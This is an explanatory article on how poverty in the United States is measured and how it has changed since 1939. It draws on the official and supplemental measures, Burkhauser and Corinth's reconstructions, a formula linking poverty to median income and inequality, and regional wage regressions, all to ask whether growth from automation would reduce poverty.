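# Poverty in rich countries and whether growth from automation would reduce it

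## What is being asked and how poverty is measured

To be poor in a rich country usually means having an income too low for what people there regard as the necessities of life. The United States publishes two poverty counts every year. Under the older one, the official poverty measure, 34.5 million people were poor in 2025, or 10.2 percent of the population. Under the newer Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM), the rate was 13.1 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026). Both rates are high for a country whose output per person has multiplied over the past century. Automation, the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before, contributed to that growth, and artificial intelligence may bring much more growth. The question is whether the poor become less poor when machines make a country much richer but taxes and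 benefits stay the same.

Whether growth from automation would reduce poverty depends partly on how poverty is measured, because growth can reduce it by one measure and not by another. Absolute poverty falls when fewer people live below a fixed standard of living, with the poverty line raised only to keep up with prices. Relative poverty falls when fewer people have incomes far below the median in their own society. Poverty can also be measured by how many people go without particular necessities, such as enough food or a visit to the doctor, whatever their recorded income.

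"Without any change in taxes and benefits" means that the tax and benefit rules stay the same. The amounts collected and paid out still change, because an income tax collects more when incomes rise and some households lose benefits when they earn more.

### Income before and after government

Market income is what a household gets from work and property. The National Academies' *An Updated Measure of Poverty* (2023), an expert panel's proposal for revising the Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM), defines it to include wages and salaries, profits from self-employment and farming, pensions, rent, interest and dividends.

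A transfer is a payment or benefit that government gives a household without buying anything from it. Examples include Social Security pensions, help with groceries under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), and refundable tax credits, which government pays even to families that owe no income tax. Disposable income is market income plus transfers minus taxes. Redistribution is the use of taxes and transfers to change the distribution of income that markets produce.

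Growth reaches people first through market income, and many of the poor have little of it. Of the 34.5 million people who were officially poor in 2025, the Congressional Research Service counted 18.3 million who lived alone or in families where nobody worked. A general rise in wages would not directly raise their incomes, though it might draw some of them into jobs.

The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, software, buildings and land. Automation can raise total income and lower the labor share at the same time. If output doubles while the labor share drops from 60 to 45 percent, total pay still rises by half. The share would have to fall to 30 percent for workers as a group to be no better off. But even a large rise in total pay could go mostly to people who already earned well.

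Gross domestic product (GDP) per person is the value of everything a country produces in a year, divided by its population. Because it is an average, it is the same whether the income from an extra trillion dollars of output goes to one family or to everybody. Median income, the income that half the population is above and half below, is a better guide to the middle, but it can rise while incomes at the bottom stay the same.

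### The official threshold

Any income-based measure of poverty needs a rule for what counts as income and an income threshold below which a household of a given size counts as poor.

In the early 1960s, Mollie Orshansky of the Social Security Administration developed what became the official US poverty thresholds, basing them on the cost of food. The official line uses the cheapest of the Department of Agriculture's four food plans, the Economy Food Plan, which the department meant for temporary or emergency use. A 1955 survey had found that the average family of three or more spent a third of its after-tax income on food, so Orshansky multiplied the cost of the plan by three. *Measuring Poverty* (1995), the National Research Council's expert review of the official measure, gives the resulting threshold for a couple with two children in 1963 as about $3,100 a year.

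This involved judgment from the beginning. The department could have designed a cheaper diet that was still nutritionally adequate if it had ignored people's wish for some variety. The plan was still tight in practice. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1965 survey of urban families in which fewer than half of those on the plan had diets that met two-thirds of the recommended nutrient allowances.

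The government has never repeated the calculation. Each year the Census Bureau only raises the old amounts in line with consumer prices. For 2025 this gives $16,330 for one person, $20,730 for a family of two, $25,590 for three and $32,970 for four. These are averages. The Bureau applies 48 thresholds, which vary with the size of the family and the ages of its members. The amounts are the same in San Francisco as in rural Mississippi.

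If the government had kept applying Orshansky's method, the poverty line would have risen, because food takes a smaller share of the budget as people grow richer and the multiplier would have increased to match. The National Research Council estimated that by 1991 the line would have been 45 percent higher. In 2024, food took only 12.9 percent of average household spending, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025). The line was originally set at three times the food budget, but today it is a fixed amount of purchasing power.

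The official measure counts cash income before taxes, including wages, Social Security and cash welfare. It excludes SNAP, housing subsidies and tax credits, so if Congress doubled all three, the official poverty rate would not change unless people changed how much they worked.

### The Supplemental Poverty Measure

The Census Bureau first published the SPM in 2011, following most of the council's advice. Its threshold is based on what families with children currently spend on food, clothing, shelter, utilities, telephone and internet. Statisticians take 82 percent of the median of that spending to represent a modest budget, then multiply by 1.2 to allow for other needs such as household supplies and personal care. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered the percentage from 83 to 82 in July 2026 when it corrected errors in its computer code, as the Census Bureau's *Revising Supplemental Poverty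 Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) explains. Many descriptions, including the Congressional Research Service's of November 2026, still give 83 percent.

Housing costs complicate the sum, because a family that owns its home outright needs less cash than one that rents. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Research Poverty Thresholds* gives the formula, here with the corrected percentage:

threshold = 0.82 × (1.2 × B − S + S*h*)

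B is median spending on the whole basic bundle, S is the shelter and utilities part of it, and S*h* is what families in the same housing situation (renters, owners with a mortgage or owners without one) spend on shelter and utilities. When S and S*h* are equal, the threshold is 0.984 × B, just under what a middle family spends on the basics alone.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 Research Supplemental Poverty Measure Thresholds* (2026) sets the poverty line for two adults and two children at $41,701 for renters, $41,323 for owners with a mortgage and $34,326 for owners without one. The official line for the same family is $32,649. The Census Bureau adjusts the housing part of the supplemental line for local rents and the whole line for family size. Needs do not grow in proportion to family size. On the scale the measure uses, a couple with one child needs about 88 percent as much as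 a couple with two.

The SPM also counts income differently. It adds SNAP, school lunches, housing and energy assistance and tax credits to cash income, and subtracts taxes, work and child care expenses, child support paid and out-of-pocket medical costs. It treats an unmarried couple living together as one unit. As a result, the two measures differ in who counts as poor as well as how many do, with 16.7 million people poor only under the SPM and 6.9 million only under the official measure.

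The SPM threshold follows spending, so growth can raise it. When middle-income families spend more on housing and food, the threshold rises even if prices have not changed, but it rises more slowly than their incomes because people spend much of any extra income on other things. Historically, spending on food, clothing and shelter has grown more slowly than total spending. The National Research Council recommended this kind of threshold partly for that reason and called it "quasi-relative". Garner and Munoz (2021), in *Choices in Defining and Estimating Poverty Thresholds*, class it as a hybrid of the absolute and relative approaches.

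### Relative lines, and an absolute line with a fuller count of income

A relative threshold is a share of current median income. Half the national median is a common choice, and the European Union uses 60 percent of the median after adjusting for household size, according to *Poverty Mapping* (2026). Many rich countries measure poverty this way. The official US line is an exception, although it began at almost exactly half the after-tax median income of four-person families in 1963. By 1992, half the median was 27 percent higher than the official line, according to the National Research Council.

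Critics of relative lines object that the choice of 50 or 60 percent is arbitrary, and that a line that moves every year gives government no stable target. When the median falls in a slump, people whose incomes have not changed can also stop counting as poor. The council replied that fixed lines change too. Experts who drew up minimum budgets early in the twentieth century set them lower in real terms than Orshansky did, and over long periods societies tend to replace an old standard with a higher one. On that view, the choice is between raising the line a little every year and raising it a lot every few decades. *Measuring the depth of multidimensional poverty with ordinal data* (2026) describes one compromise, the "weakly relative" lines of Ravallion and Chen, which rise with average income but never drop below an absolute floor.

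In *Evaluating the Success of President Johnson's War on Poverty*, Burkhauser, Corinth and colleagues (2019) built what they call a full-income poverty measure. They chose thresholds that reproduce the official poverty rate of 1963 and raised them only with prices, using an index that shows less inflation than the one in the official measure. They counted income after taxes and included tax credits, food and housing benefits, and the market value of health insurance. They then made a second version, identical except that its thresholds grow with median income. For 2019, the first version gives a poverty rate of 1.6 percent and the second gives 16.0 percent.

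Counting health insurance is the most contentious part of this, because people can't pay rent with it. *A Guide to Interpreting Recent Developments to Poverty Measures* (Wimer, Johnson and Smeeding, 2026) attributes the very low rate largely to the inclusion of health insurance and the age of the threshold.

### Going without necessities

All of these measures use income as a proxy for hardship. A household with savings can live decently on a low income for a while, and one just above the poverty line can run out of food because its rent is high. Some researchers therefore ask people directly what they lack. Mack and Lansley's deprivation index, which the National Research Council describes, includes only items that at least half of survey respondents call necessary. It also separates people who cannot afford an item from people who do not want it. The United Kingdom and Australia publish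 measures of material deprivation alongside their income statistics. The US Census Bureau does not, and the federal government recently canceled its annual survey of food insecurity, as Wimer and colleagues note.

What counts as a necessity changes as a country gets richer. The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen argued in 1983 that poverty is absolute in capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do, and relative in the resources needed to do it. For example, being able to hold down a job is much the same capability in any decade, but it once took a pair of boots and later took a telephone or a car. Growth can therefore raise both people's incomes and the cost of escaping deprivation.

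### Five households whose incomes double

An invented example of five renting households, each with four people, shows how much the income measures can differ. It leaves out taxes, benefits and work expenses. At the start, the middle household spends $33,500 on the basics, which makes the SPM-style threshold about $33,000. Every household's income then doubles while prices stay the same. The middle household moves to a better home, eats better, and spends 50% more on the basics.

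| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes | $20,000; $28,000; $60,000; $90,000; $200,000 | $40,000; $56,000; $120,000; $180,000; $400,000 |
| Absolute line | $33,000: two poor | $33,000: none poor |
| SPM-style line | $33,000: two poor | about $49,400: one poor |
| Relative line (half the median) | $30,000: two poor | $60,000: two poor |

If all incomes rise by the same proportion, enough growth eliminates absolute poverty but leaves relative poverty unchanged. Even a tenfold rise would not reduce relative poverty, because the relative poverty line would rise just as fast as incomes.

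The SPM result depends on how the middle household spends its new money. If its spending on the basics rises by less than about 21 percent, both poor households escape poverty. If it rises by between about 21 and 70 percent, only one does, and if it rises by more than that, neither does. The actual 2025 thresholds use spending data from spring 2020 to spring 2025, so a sudden boom would raise incomes at once but the thresholds only gradually. SPM poverty would therefore dip for a few years until the thresholds caught up.

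Something like this happened on a small scale in 2024, when the SPM thresholds rose by more than 5 percent and the official ones by 2.9 percent. The Census Bureau's *How Updating Annual Poverty Thresholds Impacts Poverty Rates* (2025) recalculated the SPM rate with thresholds that rose only with general inflation, and found a rate 0.6 percentage points below the published one. Part of the extra rise in the SPM thresholds may reflect rising housing costs, which have more weight in the SPM's price index than in the general one, so a rising SPM threshold does not always mean that living standards are rising.

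The example also assumes that everyone shares equally in the growth. Suppose instead that the richest household owns all the machines and receives the whole increase, so its income rises from $200,000 to $598,000 while the other four households' incomes stay the same. Average income still doubles, from $79,600 to $159,200. The median income and the middle household's spending do not change, so all three poverty lines stay the same, and the same two households are poor under each.

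## Poverty in the United States since 1939

The official poverty rate in the United States was 22.4 percent in 1959, the first year with figures. It fell through the 1960s and reached 11.1 percent in 1973. Since then it has mostly risen in recessions and fallen in recoveries. The Congressional Research Service lists peaks of 15.2 percent in 1983 and 15.1 percent in both 1993 and 2010, with lows of 11.3 percent in 2000 and 10.5 percent in 2019. The 2025 rate of 10.2 percent is the lowest on record but less than one percentage point below the 1973 rate.

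Even that small improvement is uncertain, because fewer households have answered the survey behind these figures since 2020, and the missing answers make poverty look lower than it is. Economic growth has also been slow to lower the official poverty rate. In the two expansions before the pandemic, the rate did not fall measurably until four to six years after the recession ended.

Poverty fell much more in some groups than the overall rate suggests. In the early 1960s more than 40 percent of families headed by a woman with no husband present were poor, compared with 20.0 percent in 2025. Such families also became more common, which kept the overall rate from falling further.

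The poverty rate under the Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM), which counts taxes and noncash benefits, fell from 11.8 percent in 2019 to 7.8 percent in 2021, then jumped to 12.4 percent in 2022, according to the Census Bureau's *Poverty Measure That Includes Government Assistance Increased to 12.4% in 2022* (2023). The economy grew in 2022, but the large payments and tax credits that Congress had sent households during the pandemic had ended. In 2025 the SPM rate was 13.1 percent, statistically unchanged from 2024.

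The government has since corrected those figures slightly. In July 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrected coding errors in its estimates of the noncash benefits that go into the SPM thresholds. The Census Bureau (2026) traced the errors to changes of method introduced in 2021. With the corrected thresholds, the SPM rate is 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points lower in each year from 2019 to 2023, and 13.0 percent instead of 12.9 percent in 2024. *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* finds no meaningful change in the trend, so the rate still falls and rebounds during the pandemic years.

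In 2025, as in 2024, the SPM threshold rose faster than prices, which largely explains why the official rate fell while the SPM rate did not. The Census Bureau's "anchored" SPM rate, which raises the previous year's threshold only for inflation, fell from 13.0 to 12.6 percent. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Official Poverty Measure and Anchored Supplemental Poverty Measure Show Poverty Rate Declined* attributes the half-point difference between the anchored and standard SPM rates to earlier growth in what families spend on basic needs, possibly during the pandemic. In the think tank's view, living conditions for people with low incomes improved modestly in 2025.

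### A series that begins before the War on Poverty

Official figures start too late to show much of how growth affected poverty before the government created most of its antipoverty programs. President Lyndon Johnson declared a War on Poverty in 1964. A major expansion of food stamps followed, along with Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs for older people and people with low incomes. *Poverty and Dependency in the United States, 1939–2023* (Burkhauser and Corinth, 2026) extends the record back by a quarter of a century. It uses the censuses of 1940, 1950 and 1960, which asked about income in the previous year, and the annual household survey from 1963 onward.

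The early censuses left large gaps in the income data. The 1940 census recorded how much each person had earned in wages, but for all other income it recorded only whether the person had received $50 or more. Burkhauser and Corinth estimated the missing farm and business incomes from what similar people reported in 1960. They added random variation so that farmers of the same age in the same state would not all have the same income. They also counted food and lodging that farm families received in kind, which raised farmers' 1939 incomes by 43 percent.

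The 1950 census asked only one person in each household its detailed income questions. If that person was the head, they also reported the family's total income, but heads tended to leave some income out. Their totals added up to $132.5 billion, compared with $152.5 billion when the census asked individuals about their own incomes. Burkhauser and Corinth scaled up the family totals to close the gap. For all three censuses, they calculated federal taxes from the rules of the time and used program records to estimate who received benefits and how much.

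As in the earlier full-income measure, the absolute poverty line is set so that the 1963 poverty rate matches the official rate of 19.5 percent, and it is adjusted only for prices in other years. In 2023 dollars, it is $11,469 for one person and $22,937 for a household of four. The relative line is 56 percent of each year's median income, which makes the two lines equal in 1963.

| | 1939 | 1963 | 2023 |
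|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute poverty | 48.5% | 19.5% | 3.7% |
| Absolute poverty, counting health insurance as income | 49.7% | 19.5% | 1.6% |
| Relative poverty | 25.4% | 19.5% | 20.8% |
| Official measure (reconstructed for 1939) | 56.1% | 19.5% | 11.1% |
| Median income for one person, in 2023 dollars | $11,550 | $20,320 | $49,169 |

In 1939 the median income was barely above the 1963 poverty line, so nearly half the population was poor by that standard. Black Americans gained the most. Their absolute poverty rate fell from 84.1 percent in 1939 to 50.6 percent in 1963 and 6.0 percent in 2023. Over the same years, the rate for Black children fell from 93.3 percent to 58.5 percent and then to 5.7 percent.

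The relative poverty rate fell by 5.9 percentage points before 1963 and then rose by 1.4 points over the next 60 years. People with low incomes became much better off than their grandparents, but about the same share of the population had incomes far below the median.

The figures for 1939 are the least certain. Burkhauser and Corinth tested other choices of price index, income definition and household unit one at a time, and the 1939 poverty rate stayed between 48.3 and 51.0 percent. They did not vary the estimates of farm and business income in these tests, so the true margin of error is wider, but only a very large error could account for the 29-point fall in poverty.

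### Why estimates of the fall differ

The official poverty rate for 2023 is about seven times the lowest figure in the table, although both measures start at 19.5 percent in 1963. Burkhauser and Corinth reconstructed the official measure themselves, then changed one feature at a time.

| Change, each added to the ones above it | Poverty rate in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Official method, reconstructed | 11.3% |
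| Use a price index that shows less inflation | 7.8% |
| Treat everyone in a household as sharing income | 6.2% |
| Subtract taxes and add tax credits | 5.0% |
| Add food, housing and school meal benefits | 3.7% |
| Add health insurance | 1.6% |

The price index makes the biggest difference. The government raises the official line with the Consumer Price Index for urban consumers. Burkhauser and Corinth use the Personal Consumption Expenditures index, which accounts more fully for people switching to something else when the price of one item rises. The gap between the two indexes is small in any one year, but it compounds over 60 years. If the consumer index overstates inflation, the official line has risen in real terms, and the official poverty rate understates progress against poverty as a result.

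Pooling income across the household matters because many unmarried couples share their money. But it also counts housemates as sharing theirs, when some split only the rent.

Counting health insurance reduces measured poverty most among older people. Valuing Medicare and Medicaid at their cost to the government lowers the poverty rate among people aged 65 and over from 5.1 to 0.6 percent. The 3.7 percent rate, which excludes health insurance, is a better guide to whether people can pay for food and rent.

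*Winning the War* (2012), by Bruce Meyer and James Sullivan, measures poverty by what families consume. Consumption shows when a household is living on savings, and measuring it avoids some of the errors in income surveys, which miss much of what poor households receive. According to the Congressional Research Service, the SPM's survey-based estimates of SNAP benefits for 2025 total $42.1 billion, while the program's records show $95.8 billion. Meyer and Sullivan's series, like the full-income measure that Burkhauser and colleagues built for 1963 to 2019, shows absolute poverty falling by more than 90 percent since the early 1960s. The agreement is reassuring because the two measures use different data, but they are not fully independent, since both teams correct for overstated inflation and keep the poverty line fixed at an old standard.

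In *Progress on Poverty?* (2016), Christopher Wimer, Liana Fox and colleagues found a smaller fall in poverty. They carried the 2012 threshold of the Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM) back to 1967, adjusting only for prices, and found that poverty had fallen by about 40 percent. Burkhauser and Corinth attribute most of the difference to the price index and the definition of income. The SPM subtracts medical and work expenses from income and does not count health insurance as income.

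The size of the decline also depends on how high the poverty line is set. If Burkhauser and Corinth set their line so that 19.5 percent of people were poor in 2023, and apply the same line to 1939, the rate in that year is 84.9 percent. With this line, the poverty rate fell by 77 percent over the 84 years, compared with 92 percent using the 1963 line.

### How much came from market income

Burkhauser and Corinth compared market income alone with the same absolute poverty line to see whether people escaped poverty through work and property or through government support. The survey did not separate market income from benefits between 1963 and 1966, so their later comparison begins in 1967.

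| Share below the absolute line | 1939 | 1959 | 1967 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market income, everyone | 48.6% | 22.5% | 17.9% | 14.0% |
| Market income, children | 62.0% | 22.9% | 16.6% | 10.3% |
| Market income, ages 18 to 64 | 40.9% | 17.3% | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Market income, 65 and over | 58.2% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 35.3% |
| After taxes and transfers, everyone | 48.5% | 21.2% | 13.7% | 3.7% |

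From 1939 to 1959, rising market income accounted for all of the fall in poverty among children and adults under 65. Child poverty fell by 39.1 percentage points whether or not taxes and benefits are included. Among older people, who had less to gain from rising wages, poverty measured by market income alone fell by only 4.9 points.

After 1967, market income did much less to reduce poverty. Market-income poverty rose from 17.9 percent to 20.0 percent in 1993, and it was mostly flat among children and working-age adults. Poverty after taxes and transfers could fall over the longer run because the government was adding more to low incomes.

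Market-income poverty then fell to 14.5 percent in 2000. It fell most among Black children, by 18.4 percentage points in seven years. Congress had tightened the rules for cash welfare and made benefits depend more on work, but jobs were also plentiful, and the series cannot separate the two effects. The rate rose to 18.6 percent in 2010, after the Great Recession, and fell to 14.1 percent by 2019. This second fall was nearly as large as the one in the 1990s and came without a similar reform, which suggests that a strong job market can reduce poverty substantially by itself. However, it mostly reversed the earlier rise, and market-income poverty fell by only half a percentage point between 2000 and 2023.

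The gap between 14.0 and 3.7 percent in 2023 does not measure how many people would become poor if government stopped helping, because some would work more and others would move in with relatives. Burkhauser and Corinth warn against treating the gap as the effect of government programs for this reason.

By one measure, a person is dependent if less than half of their household's income, after taxes and transfers, comes from the market. Among adults aged 18 to 64, the dependency rate was 2.9 percent in 1939 and 2.7 percent in 1959. It reached 9.5 percent in 1993, fell to 6.8 percent in 2000 and rose to 11.3 percent in 2010. It briefly reached 15.2 percent during the pandemic and was 7.6 percent in 2023. Among Black adults in this age group, it rose from 5.7 percent in 1959 to 13.3 percent in 2023.

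Burkhauser and Corinth regard this as a drawback, and point out that Johnson wanted people to become self-reliant. But the measure counts unemployment insurance and Social Security as government support, as well as welfare, so a laid-off worker can count as dependent, and so can a retiree who paid contributions for 40 years. In 2023, 45.1 percent of people aged 65 and over were dependent by this definition. If automation cut people's earnings and government support replaced the lost income, dependency would rise even if nobody became poor.

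### Whether growth could have done it alone

The years before 1963 are the best American evidence that growth can reduce poverty without redistribution. Absolute poverty fell by 29 percentage points while few working-age people relied on government for most of their income. Burkhauser and Corinth conclude that the major reduction in poverty in that period did not require a greatly expanded safety net. Whether growth would have the same effect in another period depends on which conditions were particular to this one.

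The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Poverty before the war*, objects to starting the series in 1939, when the US economy had not fully recovered from the Depression and was about to enter the wartime boom. The series therefore includes the recovery but not the collapse before it. Burkhauser and Corinth had little choice, because earlier censuses did not ask about income. Still, some of the early gain must have come from putting idle people and factories back to work, which an economy near full employment can't repeat.

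Growth was also unusually fast. Matthews calculates that real gross national product per person, a measure similar to GDP per person, grew by 3.16 percent a year from 1939 to 1963, 2.43 percent a year over the next 24 years, and 1.61 percent a year over the 24 after that. He infers that the country could not have kept reducing poverty at the old pace through market incomes, and that the 1960s programs were probably necessary for further progress.

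Slower growth cannot fully explain what happened next. Output per person grew by 2.43 percent a year between 1963 and 1987, a total rise of more than three-quarters. Yet market-income poverty, measured against a fixed line, was higher in 1993 than in 1967.

In the earlier period, incomes near the bottom had grown faster than incomes in the middle. The effect on poverty can be estimated from the absolute and relative series. Median income rose by 76 percent between 1939 and 1963, when the absolute line equaled 56 percent of the median. In 1939, 25.4 percent of people had incomes below 56 percent of the median, so the same share would have been below the absolute line in 1963 if every income had risen by 76 percent. The actual rate was 19.5 percent. By this estimate, equal proportional growth accounts for about 23 percentage points of the fall in absolute poverty, and the narrowing of incomes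 accounts for about 6.

Most of the decline in relative poverty came early, with the rate falling from 25.4 to 21.3 percent between 1939 and 1949. Pay differences shrank sharply in the 1940s, a change economic historians call the Great Compression. War industries needed large numbers of less skilled workers, and wartime wage controls allowed larger raises for low-paid workers than for high-paid ones. Growth from automation could easily widen pay differences instead.

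In 1939 the absolute poverty line was almost equal to the median income, so any growth that reached ordinary workers was bound to lift millions of people above it. By 2023 the same line was 23 percent of the median, and most people still below it were not ordinary workers. The official poverty line is higher, but the pattern in 2025 was similar. According to the Congressional Research Service, 1.6 percent of working-age adults with full-time, year-round jobs were poor that year, and 28.2 million of the 34.5 million poor people lived in families without any such worker.

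However, the new programs may have slowed the growth of market incomes at the bottom after 1967, because benefits that shrink as earnings rise can discourage work and may also affect whether people marry. If so, the comparison with the earlier period would understate what growth can do. Burkhauser and Corinth raise this possibility but do not claim to have shown it. They write that their results "cannot establish whether poverty would have fallen after 1963" without the War on Poverty, partly because growth slowed at about the same time.

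They do claim that poverty fell no faster after 1963 than before. To compare the two periods fairly, they set the poverty line so that 19.5 percent of people were poor at the start of each. Over 24 years, the rate fell to 5.8 percent in the earlier period and 7.8 percent in the later one. When health insurance is counted, poverty fell slightly more in the later period, by 14.5 percentage points compared with 14.0. The two declines were about equal, but market income accounted for nearly all of the first and government transfers for a large part of the second.

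### Is a 1963 standard too low?

One person at the 1963 poverty line, in 2023 dollars, has about $956 a month for rent, food and everything else. For a family of four, that line is about 30 percent below the official one for 2025 and 45 percent below the Supplemental Poverty Measure line for renters. Two years of inflation explain only a small part of either gap. Critics can reasonably say that a rate of 3.7 percent shows how few Americans still live as the poor did in 1963, but is of little use for judging how many can afford what people need now.

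Burkhauser and Corinth accept that any poverty line is arbitrary. They chose theirs to judge Johnson's War on Poverty by Johnson's own standard, and they show that absolute poverty has fallen a great deal since 1939 wherever the line is drawn. They also cite Robert Lampman, an economist who helped design that standard and opposed frequent changes to the line. He described ending income poverty as "a one-time operation in pursuit of a goal unique to this generation" and said the next generation would set its own goals.

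Burkhauser and Corinth tried that idea by resetting the poverty line about every 20 years so that 19.5 percent of people were poor at the start of each period.

| Period | Poverty rate at the start | Poverty rate 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–1959 | 19.5% | 7.7% |
| 1963–1983 | 19.5% | 9.7% |
| 1983–2003 | 19.5% | 10.4% |
| 2003–2023 | 19.5% | 12.5% |

This is good evidence against the claim that the whole decline depends on an outdated standard. In each of these periods, at least a third of the initial poverty, and in some cases most of it, was gone 20 years later. But the declines became smaller each time, even though these rates include taxes and benefits, which raised low incomes more in the later periods.

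The measured change in poverty also depends on the starting year. With the line reset in 1973, poverty rose from 19.5 percent that year to 22.2 percent in 1983, just after a deep recession. By 1993 it was still 18.5 percent, so two decades of growth and government benefits together had reduced it by only one percentage point.

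## How poverty depends on median income and inequality

A formula shows how the poverty rate depends on median income and inequality. Regressions, which estimate how one quantity changes with several others, show how large each effect has been in the United States.

### A formula for the poverty rate

Most people have modest incomes and a few have very large ones, so the distribution of income is lopsided. The logarithm of income is more symmetrical, and economists often treat it as a bell curve, or normal distribution. The median income, *m*, and the spread, *s* (the standard deviation of log income), then describe the whole distribution. A person at the 90th percentile (richer than 90 percent of people) has about 7 times the income of a person at the 10th when *s* is 0.75, and about 13 times when *s* is 1.0.

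The share of people below a poverty line *z* is

poverty rate = Φ((ln *z* − ln *m*) / *s*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the poverty line equals the median, the expression in brackets is zero and Φ(0) is one half, so half the population is poor. Measured against the 1963 poverty line, the United States was close to this case in 1939.

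With a relative poverty line at half the median, *z* equals 0.5*m* and the expression becomes ln(0.5)/*s*. The median cancels out, so the poverty rate depends only on the spread. For a spread of 0.75, the expression equals −0.92, which gives a poverty rate of about 18 percent.

With an absolute line, both numbers matter. Suppose the line starts at 0.4 times the median and then stays fixed while the median doubles.

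| | Spread | Absolute poverty | Relative poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75 | 11.1% | 17.8% |
| Median doubles | 0.75 | 1.6% | 17.8% |
| Median doubles and spread rises | 1.00 | 5.4% | 24.4% |
| Median doubles and spread rises further | 1.32 | 11.1% | 30.0% |

The spread would have to reach about 1.32 to cancel the effect of a doubled median. A person at the 90th percentile would then have about 29 times the income of a person at the 10th, up from 7. So if the median doubles, absolute poverty will almost certainly fall.

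But doubling GDP per person does not necessarily double median income. In this distribution, average income equals the median multiplied by e^(*s*²/2), so a wider spread pulls the average further above the median. If average income doubles while the spread rises from 0.75 to 1.0, the median rises by only 61 percent and absolute poverty falls to 8.2 percent. If the spread rose to about 1.07, absolute poverty would not fall at all.

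The same growth also reduces poverty by less as poverty falls, because fewer people have incomes just below the line. A 10 percent rise in the median reduces poverty by 2.2 percentage points when the line is at 0.4 times the median, but by 0.4 points when it is at 0.2 times the median.

### How well the formula fits

A spread of 0.75 is realistic for income after taxes and benefits, adjusted for household size. Burkhauser and Corinth found that 20.8 percent of Americans had incomes below 56 percent of the median in 2023, which implies a spread of 0.71. With that spread, the formula predicts that 2.1 percent of people fall below Burkhauser and Corinth's absolute poverty line, but they found 3.7 percent. The real distribution has more very low incomes than a bell curve would have.

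Household income before taxes shows the same pattern. Contreras (2026), in *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground*, gives the Census Bureau's figures for 2025: about $20,010 at the 10th percentile, $87,460 at the median and $261,300 at the 90th. The gap between the top and bottom figures implies a spread of 1.0. But the lower half of the distribution implies 1.15 and the upper half 0.85, whereas the two would be equal in a bell curve. The figures also don't adjust for the different needs of households, such as a retiree living alone and a family of five.

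The formula also cannot include people with no income, because zero has no logarithm. Benefits leave many households with similar incomes, and a smooth curve does not show this bunching. Poverty lines vary with household size, so the formula can use a single *z* only if each income is first divided by a measure of the household's needs.

A change in the median can also change the spread. If wages double, the median rises, but a disabled person living on a fixed benefit gets nothing extra. The lower half of the income distribution becomes more spread out, even if relative pay differences among workers stay the same.

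### Wages and poverty in nine regions

National statistics provide only one poverty rate a year, and many things that could affect it change in the same year. Regional statistics allow more comparisons, because New England's economy can boom while Texas's slumps.

Hoynes, Page and Stevens (2006), in *Poverty in America*, used nine US regions over 37 years, from 1967 to 2003, which gave them 333 observations. They studied the official poverty rate among people under 65 and estimated this equation:

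poverty rate = *a* + *b*₁ × unemployment rate + *b*₂ × ln(median wage) + *b*₃ × ln(median wage ÷ 20th-percentile wage) + region effect + year effect

Wages are the weekly earnings of men who worked full time. The ratio of the median wage to the 20th-percentile wage measures inequality in the lower half of the wage distribution, where it matters most for poverty. Region effects remove permanent differences between regions, and year effects remove anything that affected the whole country equally in a given year.

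| Coefficient | 1967–2003 | 1967–1979 | 1980–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.453 | 0.898 | 0.603 |
| Log of median wage | −0.145 | −0.251 | −0.124 |
| Log of median ÷ 20th-percentile wage | 0.262 | 0.266 | 0.102 |

Over the full period, poverty was about 0.5 percentage points higher when unemployment was one point higher, and about 1.5 points lower when the median wage was 10 percent higher. It was about 2.5 points higher when the inequality ratio was 10 percent higher, which is more than enough to offset a 10 percent rise in the median wage. The inequality ratio rose by roughly 10 percent between 1975 and 1985.

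All three relationships weakened after 1980. The coefficient on unemployment fell by a third, the one on the median wage by half, and the one on inequality by about 60 percent. Hoynes and colleagues suggest this happened because more families had a second earner, so a husband's job loss hurt the family less. But the coefficients still fell when they added women's employment to the equation. A drop in the share of people with incomes near the poverty line cannot explain much of the change either, because nonelderly poverty was about as high in 2003 as in 1967.

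They then estimated how these labor-market changes alone would have affected poverty. The coefficients for the full period predicted a larger rise in poverty than actually occurred, while predictions from the later coefficients were close to the actual rate after 1980. Wages therefore still affected poverty, though less than before. On this evidence, poverty stayed high mainly because median wages stagnated and low wages fell relative to the median.

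*Poverty, Income Distribution, and Growth* (Blank and Card, 1993), an earlier regional study, reached similar conclusions with data from 1973 to 1991. A 5 percent rise in median hourly wages was associated with a fall in poverty of 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. Wage inequality, measured by the standard deviation of log wages, rose by about 0.05 in the 1980s, and a rise of that size was associated with an increase in poverty of 0.9 to 1.0 points.

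They also estimated the relationship separately for different kinds of families, counting people who live alone as families of one.

| Head of family | Average poverty rate | Change in poverty when the median wage is 10% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Single, with children | 41.9% | −2.7 points |
| Single, no children | 18.9% | −1.4 points |
| Married, with children | 7.4% | −0.5 points |
| Married, no children | 3.7% | −0.4 points |
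| Elderly | 16.9% | −0.4 points |

The estimate for elderly heads is too imprecise to rule out zero effect. Their poverty rate fell by 4.6 points between 1979 and 1989, although the decade's labor-market changes predicted a rise of 1.0 point. Blank and Card consider this consistent with growth in older people's income from sources other than work. Single parents had much more to gain from higher wages, but a 10 percent rise in wages went with a fall of only about one-sixteenth in their very high poverty rate.

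### Family structure and immigration

Changes in the mix of family types pushed poverty up. Hoynes and colleagues calculated that if each type of family had kept its 1967 poverty rate while the mix changed as it did, nonelderly poverty would have risen from 13.3 percent in 1967 to 17.0 percent in 2003. The actual rate in 2003 was 12.8 percent.

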